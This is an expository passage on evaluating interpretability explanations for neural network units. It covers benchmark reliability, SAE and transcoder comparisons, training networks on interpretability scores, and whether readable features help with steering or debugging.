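Researchers can use a random network to test whether a method finds things that aren't there, but they need units with known functions to test whether it finds things that are. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions and had language models work out what each one does without seeing inside it. Most of the functions transform numbers or strings of letters. The functions most like units take a word and return a number between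 0 and 1 that measures how closely the word relates to a concept, such as road transport. Sixty of these respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic unit does.

In one case, GPT-4 tested a function on ordinary words, and the function returned 0.98 for "car" and almost 0 for "cat" and "house". GPT-4 then tried other vehicles, which scored 0.98 for "bus", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and almost 0 for "boat". After a few more tests, it correctly described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles.

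Another language model scores each description by using it to pick which of three examples fits, so guessing gives a score of 0.33. The table shows GPT-4's results for the concept functions and for functions that return a fact, such as a country's capital.

| What GPT-4 could use | Concepts | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Ten given examples, two of them relevant | 0.89 | 0.74 |
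| Both | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The models did badly on concepts when they used experiments alone, because they tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. This is a good reason to start from a unit's exemplars and then experiment.

The best model that relied on its own experiments failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so this figure is a poor guide to current ones, but one kind of error is still worth checking for. GPT-4 often described a function's general behaviour but missed an exception, for example that a function returning countries' capitals returned "undefined" for countries in Asia. The scoring is lenient about this error, because only two of the ten questions about such a function concern the exception. A description that misses it can still score at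 least 0.8.

### Stable averages and unstable units

A test should also give roughly the same score when someone repeats it. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether automated interpretability scores are this consistent.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. Each time, the test picked a random set of features and had language models explain and score them. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004, or about 0.5% of the average. If two SAEs were each tested once, their scores would need to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

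By contrast, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found the scores of *single* features very unstable. They scored about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

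The variance within a feature is how much its score changes when only the procedure changes. A reliability of 1 means the procedure makes no difference, and one near 0 means a feature's score barely predicts what it would score next time. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
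| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The low reliability across different collections of texts may be partly legitimate, because a feature can mean one thing in novels and another in computer code. But reliability was also poor for every score across random draws from the same collection, which this can't explain. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, which for ten out of 250 is less than one feature in common.

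These choices also mattered more than the design of the SAE. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while the choice among three SAE designs accounted for less than 7%. A radically better design than these three might make a larger difference.

Both studies can be right because averaging removes most of the noise. Suppose repeated scores of one feature have a standard deviation of 0.12. If the noise is independent, the average over 1,000 features has a standard deviation of only 0.12 / √1,000, or about 0.004. But two single features would have to differ by about 0.33 for us to be confident that one was really better explained. Chanin's 0.5% also reflects only changes in the random seed, with the texts and the language models held fixed. In the other study, Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections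 of texts.

A repeatable average may still be uninformative. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each, and the automated interpretability score did not clearly distinguish the variants. Two other scores in the same set of benchmarks, which measure how removing features affects simple classifiers, sometimes got worse as an SAE trained. A comparison with an untrained SAE would have exposed this problem.

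For a claim about one unit, only the reliability of that unit's own score matters. If a Pythia feature has a detection score of 0.90, the average is about 0.67, and the reliability is 0.18, then the feature's expected score on a new draw is 0.67 + 0.18 × (0.90 − 0.67), or about 0.71. A researcher who picks the best-scoring features from a single run as examples is therefore mostly showing features that scored high by chance.

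Repeating the test helps if the scores contain some signal. By a standard formula, averaging 14 draws would raise a reliability of 0.18 to about 0.75, which researchers usually consider good. Averaging more draws would be unlikely to help for simulation and purity, whose reliability across draws was about zero. Low reliability can also mean that the features' explanations fit about equally well, in which case ranking the features would not be very informative.

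## How the choice of score decides what counts as progress

Researchers use scores to check individual explanations and to decide which methods to develop. If a new kind of SAE scores higher than the last one, other researchers build on it. After a few rounds of this, the field has got better at whatever the score measures.

### The case for a common score

Without a score, researchers have to judge methods by examples, which can easily impress them. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*, a forum post, cites saliency maps as one case of a familiar pattern, in which pretty pictures convince a method's inventors and others that it works, but it turns out to work less well than they thought. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that a research community can hardly make progress until it agrees on what to optimize.

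Chanin describes SAE design as a series of many small changes, in which each researcher starts from whichever variant won last time. Small gains add up if the score ranks variants reliably, but otherwise people adopt changes that only look better and miss real improvements. For example, automated interpretability scores are so noisy that a variant whose true score is 0.001 higher would beat its predecessor in only about 57% of single comparisons.

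Cost also affects which score becomes the standard. According to Zhang and Wang, OpenAI's and EleutherAI's systems dominate the automated scoring of explanations, and EleutherAI's made large-scale scoring affordable. But being affordable and widely used doesn't show that a system measures the right thing.

### Training on the score

When Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the machine interpretability score, they wrote, "Whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize." They hoped that developers would eventually train networks to score well on it. Training calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, so a score can be part of the loss only if the same calculation can be done for the score. They called for a version of their score that would allow this.

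Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, had already trained on a different automated measure. They used a model that matches images with text to place every neuron in the same space as a list of concept words, then added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss + average distance from each concept to its nearest neuron

They trained two sizes of scene classifier with and without the extra term and counted the neurons in the second-to-last layer that matched some concept well enough to be called interpretable.

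| Network | Extra term | Accuracy | Average distance | Interpretable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 47.5% | 0.39 | 106 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 48.3% | 0.36 | 148 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 49.1% | 0.31 | 544 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 49.3% | 0.27 | 361 |

The distance fell in both networks, as expected, because they were trained to reduce it. But the number of interpretable neurons rose by 39% in ResNet-18, the smaller network, and fell by 34% in the larger one. Khan and colleagues write that their method increases interpretability, which is true only of ResNet-18.

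The two measures can give different results because the distance depends only on the neuron nearest to each concept. Suppose there are ten concepts and 100 neurons. If ten neurons each match a different concept perfectly, the distance is zero, even if the other 90 match none.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the design of language models instead of the loss. They wanted to push each feature into a neuron of its own, so they replaced the function that turns a neuron's sum *x* into its activation with

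SoLU(*x*ᵢ) = *x*ᵢ × exp(*x*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*x*ⱼ) over all neurons *j* in the layer)

With this function, neurons with large sums suppress the rest, and a feature spread over several neurons shrinks. On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the average from a list of activations and rescales the list to a fixed size. The models then performed about as well as ordinary ones at sizes up to 50 billion parameters, the largest the researchers trained.

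To see whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, some of the researchers looked at about 20 texts that strongly activated each neuron. They spent a minute or two per neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, and with 60 neurons from each version, that difference could easily be due to chance.

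Elhage and colleagues suspected that the new design had also hidden some features. This could happen in a hypothetical layer of eight neurons where one feature uses a single neuron and another is spread over four, with both equally strong in overall size (the square root of the sum of the squares).

| | Feature in one neuron | Feature in four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 4, then seven zeros | 2, 2, 2, 2, then four zeros |
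| After SoLU | 3.5, then seven zeros | 0.44 four times, then four zeros |
| Overall size after SoLU | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Overall size after LayerNorm | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The raters looked only at strong activations, taken from before LayerNorm, where the spread-out feature is faint. A rater could therefore mark every neuron in such a layer as interpretable without noticing the spread-out feature, even though later layers receive both features at full strength.

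The researchers found signs of this in a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand texts by whether they fit that description. Among weak activations, unrelated texts were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but they thought the effect was too large to be an accident. They still considered the new design an improvement, because it let them understand neurons in early layers that they had not been able to understand before.

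In a note added later, they were more pessimistic about the rating itself. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least once someone optimizes for clean strong activations. The rating might thus have been a decent guide to ordinary networks but a bad one for networks designed to do well on it.

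Developers may not want every unit to have a single meaning. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls the question unsettled, citing one study in which discouraging units from having single meanings improved performance and another that found such units more common in more capable models.

### Better units, same network

A score for units can also rise while the network's calculation stays the same. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that splits a polysemantic unit into several cleaner ones. The method takes the inputs that activate the unit most, calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed, and groups inputs with similar contributions. It then creates a subunit for each group and divides the original weights among the subunits so that their activations always add up to the original sum.

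For example, suppose a unit computes 2 × (dog unit) + 3 × (violin unit). The method could split it into a dog subunit, 2 × (dog unit), and a violin subunit, 3 × (violin unit). Each subunit has one meaning, so the average score goes up.

The split shows where the unit's activity comes from and lets a researcher change the dog part alone. Unlike SAEs, which only approximate the activations they rewrite, this method loses nothing. But the next layer receives only the total, which is 6 whether the dog unit is at 3 or the violin unit is at 2. A table of scores would show progress, even though we understand no better than before how the network works despite this ambiguity.

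A cruder way to raise an interpretability score is to accept a worse model. A ResNet-50's machine interpretability score peaks early in training, so a developer could score well by stopping there, but the result would be a bad classifier. Elhage and colleagues give the extreme example of replacing a neural network with a linear regression, which is easy to interpret but probably performs terribly.

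Duplicate units can raise an average score, so *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures redundancy separately from the clarity of each unit. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that people could use to inflate automated interpretability scores.

### Neurons fall and rise again

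The choice of score has mattered most in the argument over whether to study neurons or learned features. Learned features usually did better than neurons when researchers judged units by their examples or by automated scores. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compares units linked to particular facts in a language model and reports an automated interpretability score of about 0.6 for SAE features, roughly four times the score for neurons. Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong units to study.

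Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how few units it takes to control a behaviour. A set of units that together produce a behaviour is called a circuit. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the units and 40 new pairs to test them, with two scores:

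- **Faithfulness:** fix every unit *outside* the circuit at its average, and measure how much of the preference for the right verb survives. A perfect circuit scores 1.
- **Completeness:** fix the units *inside* the circuit instead. A perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing else can do the job.

Both scores are scaled so that the intact model gets 1 and the model with every unit fixed gets 0. Suppose the preference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every unit fixed. If it is 4.8 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95.

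About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, so circuits need about as few neurons as SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favored SAE features partly because their baseline was the output of the block that contains the neurons, a list of numbers made by mixing the neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by switching to a less noisy way of estimating each neuron's contribution.

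They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 important ones and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's answer for five of the six. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

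This is good evidence that some neurons matter individually, but a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret. The 23 neurons were selected by hand, and the researchers say that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Subject–verb agreement is also a simple behaviour, and other behaviours might need far more neurons than features.

#### Transcoders

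Transcoders are another common alternative to neurons, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses them to trace circuits. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations, while a transcoder learns to produce the layer's output from its input. Like an SAE, a transcoder has many features, with only a few active at a time, and each feature has an encoder direction (what activates it) and a decoder direction (what it adds to the output).

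A neuron also has two such directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with transcoder features in 13 publicly available transcoders. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if both of its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the later layers, neuron features accounted for more than half of all feature activity. In Google's Gemma models, the share rose from 58% in the smallest to 83% in the largest.

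Their share by number is smaller, between 6% and 37% of the features in those layers, and they are rare in early layers. So "many transcoder features are neurons in disguise" is a fair summary for late layers, particularly if we weight features by how often they are active.

Neuron features also recur more reliably. When the researchers trained a transcoder with 32,000 features twice, about 9,800 features appeared both times, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, and slightly less than half of them were neuron features. If a feature disappears when someone retrains the transcoder, it's hard to argue that the language model itself contains it.

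Whether neurons or learned features do better depends on the question:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How well do automated explanations fit the units? | SAE features do better (*The Knowledge Microscope*) |
| How few units control subject–verb agreement? | Neurons and SAE features are about equal (Arora and colleagues) |
| Does a simplified layer keep the model's predictions the same? | Neurons do better, after an added correction (Shabalin and Piotrowski) |
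| Does a simplified layer reproduce the original layer's output? | Transcoders do better (Shabalin and Piotrowski) |
| Do a unit's strongest activations have one meaning? | Neurons and transcoder features are about equal (Shabalin and Piotrowski) |
| Do activations from its whole range have one meaning? | Transcoder features do better (Shabalin and Piotrowski) |

In the third row, neurons scored better than transcoders only after the researchers trained a correction to the layer's output, partly on the same measure used in the comparison. Without that correction, keeping the most active neurons and dropping the rest gave poor predictions. Transcoders normally learn only to reproduce the layer's output, and they did that more accurately than the neurons.

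A single score can be misleading. In one test, researchers looked for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The chosen neurons had a nearly perfect average AUC of 0.988. The researchers then checked whether the text that most activated each chosen unit contained the phrase. It did in 76% of cases for transcoder features, but in almost none for neurons. The neurons separated the test examples well even though they weren't phrase detectors in the ordinary sense.

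Shabalin and Piotrowski describe one case in which Gemma represented "red" with three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined neurons into a cleaner feature for the colour. They don't conclude that transcoders are useless, but they are unsure how often the model itself uses such combinations.

### Do readable features steer better?

Researchers want readable features partly so they can use them to control a model. In steering, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. For example, strengthening a "cake" feature should produce more text about cake.

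Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity (how few features are active at once). They measured interpretability by detection. They measured steering by having a language model give the resulting text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

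Kendall's tau between the two rankings of SAEs was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. At 0.298, the more interpretable of two random SAEs would also be better for steering about 65% of the time, which is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing an SAE.

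The relationship also varied with sparsity. Tau was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active at a time, and −0.22 among those with about 520, though the second figure could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues next selected features by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by 53% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. They infer that interpretability is irrelevant for the best steering features. However, they describe correlating interpretability with the *gain* from selection. An SAE that steered well before selection may have less to gain, so a zero correlation with the gain wouldn't show that more interpretable SAEs steer no better after selection.

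The comparison also uses average scores for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether features with better explanations steer better within one SAE. Still, a modest correlation is about what we should expect, because detection tests a claim about what a feature responds to, while steering tests a claim about what it causes. For example, a feature can respond to text about cake without making the model write about cake.

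### Accuracy or usefulness?

Some researchers would judge explanations mainly by whether they are accurate, and others by whether they help someone do a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a formula for one kind of usefulness:

debugging utility = P(error fixed with the explanation) − P(error fixed without it)

If engineers fix 60 of 100 errors with explanations and 45 of 100 without, the utility is 0.15.

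The best argument for scoring by usefulness is that it is harder to fake than accuracy. A method can become more accurate on a test through weak activations, split units or quirks of the data, but engineers who fix more errors have really benefited. Accurate predictions of a unit's activation are also of little use in themselves, because anyone with access to the network can run it and get the exact value. There is some evidence that explanations can help people in practice. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* reports that they can more than double the productivity of people auditing a model's decisions.

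The best argument for scoring explanations by accuracy rather than usefulness is that a false explanation can be useful until conditions change. Suppose unit 142, the invented wheel unit, actually responds to anything round. In street photographs nearly all the round things are wheels, so the label "wheels" helps an engineer fix mistakes about vehicles just as well as the right label would. But the label will mislead the same engineer when the photographs show a factory full of pipes and dials. A test of usefulness covers only the tasks someone thought to include, and people often want to understand a network because they can't list everything it might be used for.

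Usefulness can also come from something other than the explanation. Wang and colleagues' selection method picks good steering features by measuring their effects, so it would work just as well without any explanation of what the features mean. A fair test of debugging would therefore need a third group of engineers, who receive plausible but wrong explanations. If they fixed 58 of the 100 errors, most of the benefit would have come from looking more carefully at the network, and only two of the extra fixes from the explanations being true.
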